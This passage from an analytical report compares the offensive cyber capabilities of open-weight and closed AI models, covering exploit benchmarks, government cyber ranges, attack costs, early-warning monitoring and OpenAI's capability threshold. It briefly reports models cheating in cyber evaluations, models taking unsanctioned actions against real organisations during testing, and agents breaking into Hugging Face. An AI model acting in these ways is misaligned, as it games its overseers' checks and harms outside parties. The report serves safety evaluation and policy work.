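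The headline figure of four to seven months comes from these two results for GLM-5.2. V4 Pro did worse on "The Last Ones" than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model. V4 Pro was therefore at least seven months behind on the long attack, and possibly much more.

Closed models have improved since Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). In a joint test by AISI and CAISI in July, the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and GLM-5.2 averaged 11, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. A completed run doesn't show that a model could break into any company, because the attack starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the machines, and setting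 off an alarm carries no penalty.

### Four months behind, with less than half the score

CAISI reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2 using mostly different tests. It fitted a separate scale for cyber ability, using the same method as for its general ability scale, and placed GLM-5.2 close to Opus 4.6.

One of CAISI's tests was CTF-Archive, a collection of difficult "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver must break a deliberately flawed system to retrieve hidden text. Another was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives both the vulnerable software and the patch that repairs it, so ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit a known flaw, not whether it can find one. Each flaw is scored on 16 capabilities, from triggering a crash up to running any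 code the attacker chooses, and the overall score is the percentage achieved across all flaws.

| Model | ExploitBench (%) | CTF-Archive Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

The four-month lag is compatible with the gap between 21% and 57% because GLM-5.2 matched the closed models of February 2026, and the frontier jumped sharply after that. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview arrived about seven months ahead of the existing trend in cyber scores, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend. GLM-5.2's lag therefore gave little indication of how long open-weight models would take to match Mythos Preview.

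Partial scores also don't show whether a model can produce a finished exploit. In the joint test two weeks later, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench but didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The leading American models achieved it on 20. A model that gets partway might save an expert some work, but it doesn't give a less skilled attacker a working exploit.

### GLM-5.3 crosses the threshold

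Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company had trained it to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, all the improvement came from additional training.

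Z.ai's own results showed a large improvement in two months. The comparison with Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, released in June, comes from Baptista and Chen's Reuters report.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench (%) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved with a two-hour budget | 29 | 105 | – |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved with a six-hour budget | 39 | 130 | – |

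The tie on CyberGym is weaker evidence of equal skill than it seems. In that benchmark, a model reads descriptions of 1,507 old vulnerabilities and tries to crash each affected program. Epoch AI suspects that leading models already score about as high as they can, because some descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, and frontier models can crash the programs at least 95% of the time when any flaw counts. On ExploitBench, where top scores could still rise, GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 by 24 points.

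Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with its own Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, counting only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 produced 50 in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Those are success rates of 12% and 14%, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The open-weight GLM-5.3 reached about the same level a little over four months after selected customers got Mythos Preview on 7 April, and its weights were released nearly five months after that date.

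Both companies could gain from this comparison, since Z.ai wants its model to look strong, and Anthropic sells closed models and has been warning about the dangers of open ones. But Anthropic's result also makes its own restricted model look easy to catch up with, and it fits Z.ai's claimed 54%, which is close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. The result is probably about right, because two competitors and a government laboratory reached similar findings.

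GLM-5.3 also outperformed the closed models of February in other tests. On a private Anthropic benchmark, it took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 did so in none. Human researchers working with GLM-5.3 also found previously unknown flaws in a browser and built a working exploit from them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks run by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

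### How the Cyber ECI is built, and why its lag is longer

Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for the same model. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October) places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on the Cyber ECI, a cyber-specific version of Epoch AI's general index.

The general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch AI has to add some. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out, it first combines 34 cyber benchmarks with the general ones and fits them all together. This gives every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α on a common scale. Epoch AI then fixes those values, sets aside all the scores that have nothing to do with cyber, and looks for the ability C that best explains each model's remaining scores:

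choose C to minimise the sum of (σ(α(C − D)) − actual score)²

The sum includes every cyber benchmark the model has been tested on, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the general index. A small penalty on large values makes the calculation run more smoothly. Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, as on the general index. To estimate uncertainty, it repeats the fit 2,000 times with resampled data and reports the middle 90% of the results.

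Because of the curve's shape, a benchmark distinguishes models best when they solve about half of it. Suppose a model improves enough to raise α(C − D) by 1. On a benchmark it solves half the time, its predicted score rises from 50% to 73%. On one where it already scores 95%, the same improvement adds only three points, which noise can easily hide. Hard benchmarks such as ExploitBench therefore provide most of the information about how the leading models differ. For the same reason, Epoch AI has to estimate the highest achievable score on each benchmark. It treats 65% as full marks on ExploitGym because the benchmark's developers think only 60 to 70% of its flaws allow arbitrary code execution.

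The stretching makes cyber scores rise at the same overall pace as general ones, so the Cyber ECI can't show whether AI is improving faster at hacking than at everything else. It doesn't distort the lag, because a follower passes a leader's old score on the same date whatever units the scale uses.

Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's launch leads to January or February 2026, around the time of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. AISI had already found GLM-5.2 level with those two models on short tasks in June. Taken together, the two estimates would mean that GLM-5.3 was no better than its predecessor, which is clearly wrong on exploits. (If Epoch AI counted from October, when it published, its figure would point to March or April and agree well with Anthropic's comparison. But a lag normally runs from the follower's release.)

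The mix of tests probably explains much of the difference. The index had about fifteen benchmarks when Epoch AI introduced it in June, including AISI's short tasks and ranges, attacks on websites, thefts from blockchain contracts, and one test of defensive work. Z.ai could have made GLM-5.3 much better at exploiting browser flaws without improving it as much elsewhere. Several of the benchmarks are also internal tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, which report scores mainly for their own models, so the index often compares models that haven't taken the same tests. The number of tries allowed per task also varies, from one to 16.

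The four-month lag from ExploitBench is the more useful figure for planning against browser exploits, while the Cyber ECI is a better guide to overall attacking ability.

### Measuring the lag by the length of tasks

Lyptus Research, like METR, measured models by their time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete. Its 291-task study found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. The newest models it covered were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, so the estimate predates Mythos Preview.

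This kind of measurement lets readers convert a lag in months into a difference in ability. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every d months, a lag of L months means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as open ones can on the same date. Lyptus found that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The lag happens to be 5.7 months too, so at any given time open models could handle tasks about half as long as closed models could.

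In February 2026, AISI estimated a shorter doubling time of 4.7 months. At that pace, frontier models can complete tasks 1.8 times as long as open-weight models can if the lag is four months, and 2.8 times as long if it is seven. Help Net Security reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin, so the same lag may now represent a larger difference in ability.

### Simulated company networks, and what an attack costs

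In November, Wired reported on a newer test by the evaluation company Vals AI, in which models tried to break into two simulated company networks. In the easier scenario, models could get in through a public website, while in the harder one they had to break into one company to reach another. Mediafax's Romanian-language article *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* gives the results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved customers can use, completed about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73%. In the harder scenario, the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek completed 21.

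DeepSeek matched or slightly beat the restricted model in some of the trials, whereas V4 Pro did poorly on "The Last Ones" earlier in the year. But the tests are too different to show how much DeepSeek improved. The results also can't be converted into a lag in months without scores from older closed models on the same two networks.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. A run with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol Daybreak. AISI found an even larger spread on its cyber ranges. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

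Open-weight models aren't always cheaper than closed ones. On another Vals AI test, in which models find and repair bugs, GLM-5.3 cost $2.69 per task, while OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Sol cost $1.34 (*CyberBench*, 2026). GLM-5.3 used more than twice as many tokens. The very low prices in these comparisons are DeepSeek's. Attackers who run a model on their own hardware pay for machines and electricity instead.

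One AISI run with Opus costs as much as about 71 runs with V4 Pro, but the extra runs are useless if V4 Pro gets stuck at the same place every time. Repeated runs help if a model succeeds occasionally. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one run out of ten, and at that rate ten independent runs would have a 65% chance of at least one success. If the network is defended, though, the failed runs might well alert someone.

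The cost of a working exploit varies a lot with its difficulty. Anthropic built one from two known flaws using the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which took eight hours of model time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40. Epoch AI spent roughly $1,000 on each working exploit it built for the Firefox browser with GLM-5.3, an amount an ordinary criminal could still afford.

### Why estimates for the same model differ

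| Follower | Test | Closed models at about that level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | "The Last Ones" (AISI) | Below Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber scale (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Full exploits on ExploitBench (Kumari) | Mythos Preview | 4–5 |
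| GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI (Barry) | Frontier of early 2026 | 6–7 |
| Open models | Time horizon of Lyptus Research (The Decoder) | – | 5.7 |

Long attacks make small differences in skill look large. In a simplified example, an attack has 32 steps and the model can't retry any of them. A model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time completes the attack 52% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes it only 19% of the time. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. This is one reason GLM-5.2 could be four months behind on AISI's short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the range.

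**Open-weight models come closest to the frontier in finding flaws.** In June the security company Semgrep found GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as Anthropic's Mythos at detecting vulnerabilities, SecureWorld's *Alert* reports, even though CAISI's tests showed GLM-5.2 far behind at exploiting them. The lag in finding flaws may be longer than the two months this result suggests, because older closed models might have done as well on Semgrep's test. Epoch AI thinks AI models were already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview, and the startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to show off Mythos Preview.

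The bug-finding half of CyberBench is harder than CyberGym because the model gets no description of the flaw. The overall scores, which include repairs, are still close together. Wonder scored highest at 80%, while GPT-6 Sol scored 78%, Kimi K3 75% and GLM-5.3 72%. Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure, which probably explains why GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, scored only 41%. An open-weight model can therefore outscore a more capable closed one just by refusing fewer tasks. Models' memory of public code also makes results harder to interpret. Irregular reviewed some of GLM-5.3's successful runs on flaws planted in public code and found that remembered code had contributed to about 80% of them.

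The estimated lag also depends on which closed models are used for comparison. For example, some early evaluations used a version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, but the version customers received in April was much better at exploits. If only publicly available models count, GLM-5.3's lag on ExploitBench falls below four months, because its reported score of 54% is well above what CAISI measured for GPT-5.5, which came out in April.

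Giving a model more tokens can raise its score as much as several months of progress would. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3-Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that equals about ten months of progress. A larger budget changes the lag only if it helps frontier and open-weight models by different amounts, and AISI's matches didn't change when it raised the limit. But AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, while attackers are limited by money. Since some open-weight models are much cheaper, comparing models at equal cost would tend to shorten their lag.

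Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI tested the closed models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off. That is the right way to compare abilities, but it doesn't measure what an ordinary customer could get those models to do.

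The choice of dates makes a smaller difference in these cases. GLM-5.3's lag grows by two weeks if it includes Z.ai's delay, and by about six more if it starts when Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview. Together, these changes would increase the lag on ExploitBench from just over four months to about six.

### Is the lag shrinking?

AISI provides the best evidence that the gap is narrowing. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it found lags of 6 to 10 months. In 2026 it found lags of 4 and 5 months on short tasks, using 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare the results with older ones. Because both sets of results come from the same organisation using the same kind of test, they are much better evidence than figures from different sources. Still, the 2026 results cover only two open-weight models, AISI has not published the 2025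 results in detail, and V4 Pro's lag of at least 7 months on the cyber range falls within the 2025 span.

Later estimates can't extend that series. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months is based on the Cyber ECI, which has a different mix of tests and might have given a longer lag in June as well. Comparing it with AISI's four to seven months therefore doesn't show whether the lag has stopped shrinking or begun to grow. Lyptus's 5.7 months is a single estimate for the whole period it studied, so it doesn't show a trend either.

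On ExploitBench, the gap in points narrowed quickly. The leading American models averaged 76% in the joint test in July, 52 points above GLM-5.2. A month later, by Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was 24 points behind Mythos 5. Some of the narrowing may reflect how heavily Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for this sort of work, and a leader approaching 100% has less room to extend its lead. But in July AISI had left open whether open-weight models would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview had made, and GLM-5.3 did so, at least for exploits, four to five months after Mythos Preview.

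The lag in cyber skill therefore probably fell between 2025 and mid-2026, but it is unclear whether it has fallen since. The most direct way to find out would be to run GLM-5.3 and its successors on AISI's original 70 tasks and on "The Last Ones".

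## Spotting a new cyber capability in the leading closed models first

The early-warning argument is that governments can learn what attackers will soon be able to do by testing the best closed models today. It depends on four premises:

1. New capabilities appear first in the models of the best-funded developers.
2. Somebody tests those models for the capability.
3. The results reach the people who must act on them.
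4. Followers take long enough to catch up that acting is still worthwhile.

In 2026 the largest advances in hacking appeared first in closed American models. Testing for them was harder because models kept becoming too capable for the tests to measure. Anthropic's staff also used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it.

### Why the biggest spenders usually get there first

Money is the main reason. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, relate a model's performance p to the amount i that its developer spends on computing power for training:

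p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, so the same money buys more performance over time. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling costs. More developers can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and a fixed budget buys more performance (the performance effect). Suppose a model can write working exploits once its performance passes some level. The developer with the largest budget reaches that level first, a company with a moderate budget follows as costs fall further, and eventually an individual can afford it too. By then the largest developer usually has a more capable model. Leading companies have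 also extended their lead by raising their spending faster than others and no longer publishing many of their algorithms.

There are exceptions. Some dangerous skills may need only a small, specialised model. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3. Followers can also catch up when leaders have little left to improve. And if a leader publishes its weights, or someone steals them, others can get the capability without paying for the training.

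Cyber skill has so far fitted the main argument fairly well. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not specifically train the model to write exploits. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, where a large budget helps most. Z.ai later gave GLM-5.3 similar skill through training aimed at cyber tasks, so specialisation can help a follower catch up, although it has not put one in the lead.

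But a developer may not know that its model has a dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some capabilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available.

### What the tests of Mythos Preview showed

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that its best public model, Opus 4.6, was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In one test, models had to write working exploits from a set of crashes in an old version of Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the benchmark as 250 trials, which would make Mythos Preview's success rate 72%.

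Nearly all the successes behind that figure used the same two bugs, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. But when Anthropic removed the two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than its predecessors. It could exploit four different bugs in total, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

The model also found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. The search that found it took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

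Zero-days are good evidence of skill because the model can't have memorised flaws that nobody had found. But they are hard for outsiders to check. More than 99% of the flaws still had no patch in April, so Anthropic kept the details secret. For some, it published a digital fingerprint that would later prove it had the details when it published the fingerprint.

AISI provided an outside check in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step test, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on "Cooling Tower", a range that imitates a network controlling industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part rather than the industrial part.

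A month later AISI tested a newer version, which doubled the success rate on "The Last Ones" and completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts, neither change is strong evidence by itself. But some of the first evaluations had used a weaker early snapshot, so their results understated the capabilities of a model that organisations were already using.

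### Seven months ahead of the trend

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months early, based on a straight line through scores on its Cyber ECI since early 2025. On that trend, models would have reached Mythos Preview's score around November 2026. Much of the jump in score came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and a test of stealing money from simulated blockchain contracts.

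Older tests were much less useful. Mythos Preview solved every task that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, in all ten tries. On several such tests it looked little better than GPT-5.5, because both scored close to the maximum. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that no public exploit test was hard enough when Anthropic announced the model. ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out over the following weeks. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so on any flaw with the standard tools, though one did so on two with a proprietary set. Anthropic ran the trials of its own models, and the benchmark's creators verified the transcripts.

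A monitor who waited for good public benchmarks would therefore not have had clear numbers until about May, roughly three months after Anthropic's staff started using the model.

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Epoch AI knew of no public test of that skill on which leading models still had room to improve. Companies with access reported far more flaws than before, but they were also spending far more on the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model's findings.

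### How much warning each monitor would have had

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at producing complete exploits on ExploitBench, and its weights came out around 28 August. We can use that date to work out how much notice different monitors could have had of this one skill.

| Who was watching | First clear sign | Months before the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | From 24 February | Up to 6 |
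| Readers of Anthropic's announcement | 7 April | Nearly 5 |
| A tester of models open to every customer | Fable 5, in June | Under 3 |
| A tester of open-weight models only | GLM-5.3's launch on 14 August | 0.5 |

The third monitor would have had a partial warning in the spring. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found GPT-5.5 could also finish one of its ranges, and concluded that recent gains were not limited to one family of models. But GPT-5.5 was much weaker at exploits. Even in June, an ordinary customer might have learned little from Fable 5, since Anthropic had said in April that it planned to block most requests for exploit development in its strong, generally released models.

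Watching restricted models therefore gave at least two extra months of notice. In May, Anthropic's Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, which meant November at the earliest. GLM-5.3 took only three months to reach that level, at least for exploits of this kind.

Restricting access to a model also doesn't stop other developers from catching up. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, thinks restriction gives more time to the well-resourced organisations that get access, while securing critical infrastructure may take years.

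### Zero Energy

By the autumn AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike "The Last Ones", it has no planted route to the target. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route either. AISI told the models to obtain the password hash of an administrator in the research part of the network and gave them no hints. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and in some systems an attacker can use it to log in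 without knowing the password.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

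Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists several reasons to be careful with this result. The most important is that a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to put behind other machines. The models had no passwords, but they didn't have to break in from outside. The test therefore shows what they could do once inside a network, but it is weak evidence of whether they could have got in.

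The network was also easier than a real one in some ways. It had automated protection but no security team to notice an attack and respond. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September onwards. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* says the network may be more secure than those of many real companies. The NCSC thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies by themselves.

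AISI plans to fix the router and test future models from both inside and outside the network, to help separate skill at breaking in from skill at moving through a network. Even with the error, the contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models is strong evidence of a jump in capability. AISI treats the result as a minimum because better tools, more money or a human guide might have improved it.

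The findings also reached people who could act on them, and fairly quickly. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, shortly before its public release, and published the results on 1 December. The prime minister had already seen them when he spoke about AI the day before publication, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The NCSC issued advice to British organisations alongside the results. Assuming a lag of four to six months, it forecast that open-weight models would have comparable skill during 2027. Counted from GPT-6 Astra's release in September, that lag would end between January and March.

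### What it takes to notice a new capability

Testers need access to a model before its release and must have their tests ready by then. AISI spent five months building the range, but tested GPT-6.2 Astra only days before its launch. An agency that starts designing a test when a new model arrives will probably finish after the model is released.

The developer's safeguards also have to be off, because otherwise a low score may only mean that the model refused or a filter stopped it. Turning them off makes testing more dangerous. AISI's standard practice in cyber tests was to disable developers' cyber filters and let the models use the internet. In one test this year, the models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. CyberScoop reports that AISI accepts its own choices contributed to some degree. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access and monitored the models'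 actions separately.

Tasks must be hard enough that the best models still fail some of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, succeeded every time. A jump like that shows that something changed, but it gives no warning and doesn't measure the size of the change. Scoring partial progress can help. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to make any progress inside V8's sandbox, although it rarely got further. If the benchmark had existed in February, it might have given an early sign that models were moving towards complete exploits.

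Large token budgets matter because a model that is cut off early looks weaker than it is. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens. With a limit of 50 million, which AISI uses for some of its short tasks, at least half the runs would have ended without a result. Mythos Preview was still making progress on AISI's ranges when it reached the limit of 100 million. But larger budgets also make tests too easy sooner. According to an earlier Help Net Security report, AISI says that without a token limit, models would succeed so often on its short tasks that it could no longer reliably estimate the length of task they can handle.

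Testers have to repeat their tests because the model may change before release, as Mythos Preview did, and because a small number of attempts can miss a real ability. A model that succeeds 26% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of failing ten times in a row. Testers also have to check high scores by reading what the model did, because AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

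### OpenAI's threshold for Astra

A developer or government should decide in advance which results would make it act, or it may argue the danger away when a valuable model is nearly ready. OpenAI has had a written policy of this kind, the Preparedness Framework, since December 2023. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the definition of its "Critical" level for cyber skill. A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things:

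- find zero-days and build working exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It announced this the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model with tools. A significant amount of the work was still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

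OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. The evidence is in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have seen public information about the software flaws in that test during training. OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 newer flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that it had found itself. In expert-led tests, Astra also built an exploit that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a web page. OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient and released Astra, initially limiting advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

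The threshold was useful partly because "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger action, so OpenAI tightened security 25 days before it was sure the threshold had been reached. But OpenAI still decides for itself what counts as "many" systems or a "well-protected" one, and whether its safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview was not triggered by a threshold. According to a footnote in the System Card, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework, did not require the restriction. Yet Anthropic's description of the model in April sounds a lot like the first half of OpenAI's definition of Critical. There was some contrary evidence, since an early snapshot failed to find any new way out of a properly configured sandbox. Still, outsiders can't directly compare the two companies' warnings. To get comparable warnings, a government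 would need to set its own threshold, apply it to every developer's models, and replace the underlying test when models master it.

### How the warning can fail

The most obvious gap in this kind of monitoring is a model that only its developer can use. Mythos Preview was in internal use for six weeks before it was announced. That was nearly a quarter of the possible warning time, which ran for roughly six months from the start of internal use to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The delay can be much longer, as it was with GPT-4. If a company keeps a strong model to itself, outsiders may first see the capability in someone else's product, unless the company tells them or a government has the power to demand access.

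Unreleased models can also do harm directly. OpenAI now plans for the possibility that a model will misuse its cyber skills during training or testing, without a malicious user directing it. Pilz and colleagues point out that states or competitors might steal a model's weights, which could give attackers the capability before defenders know it exists.

**Trend lines can miss sudden jumps.** The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI had already cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7 before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the trend again. AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026, but progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

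One reason, according to Pilz and colleagues, is that a model's underlying performance tends to improve smoothly, but a practical skill may appear abruptly once the model is good enough at every part of a task. Anthropic had some notice during Mythos Preview's training, when early signs suggested very strong general abilities, but outsiders had only the published trend. It makes sense for outsiders to plan with trends but test every new leading model, even when the trend suggests that nothing important is due.

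The early-warning argument also fails if a follower gets ahead on a particular skill. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on the flaw-finding test CyberGym (84.5% against 83.8%), but the difference is about ten tasks out of 1,507 and could easily be chance. More importantly, Mythos Preview had scored 83% in April, so a monitor watching closed models would have known about that level of skill four months before GLM-5.3 appeared.

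It would be much more worrying if a follower took a real lead on a harder test. This could happen if the follower trained heavily for one kind of attack while the leading companies worked on something else. Testing closed models would then give no warning of that skill, and evaluators could discover it only by testing the follower's model.

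## Testing a new open-weight model when it comes out

Tests of closed models help forecast what open-weight models will be able to do, but someone still has to test each new open-weight model to check the forecast. Testers need to find out quickly how much the model could help an attacker, because people start downloading it on the first day. CAISI (2026) describes one way to do this in detail in its assessment of GLM-5.2, which it finished on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the model.

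### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI began by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on cloud servers it controlled, rather than using a service run by Z.ai or another company. A hosting company can filter requests or run a slightly different version of the model, so a test through its service may not show what an attacker with a private copy would get. CAISI warns that this difference matters most when testing safeguards.

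GLM-5.2 comes in two versions, one that stores each parameter in 16 bits and one that uses 8. The 8-bit version needs half the memory but may perform slightly worse. CAISI chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to run it for its own customers. CAISI also used the settings Z.ai recommends, including the maximum amount of thinking.

Next, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, GPQA-Diamond and the maths competition AIME 2026, and reproduced the results. As with DeepSeek V4 Pro, this checked for mistakes in CAISI's installation. It also showed that the 8-bit version had lost little accuracy.

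CAISI then fixed the tools and the budget. On most of the longer tasks, every model worked through the same simple agent program, which lets the model choose an action, shows it the result and repeats. An agent rereads its whole history before each step, so counting every token equally would use up the budget on rereading. CAISI weights the tokens instead:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

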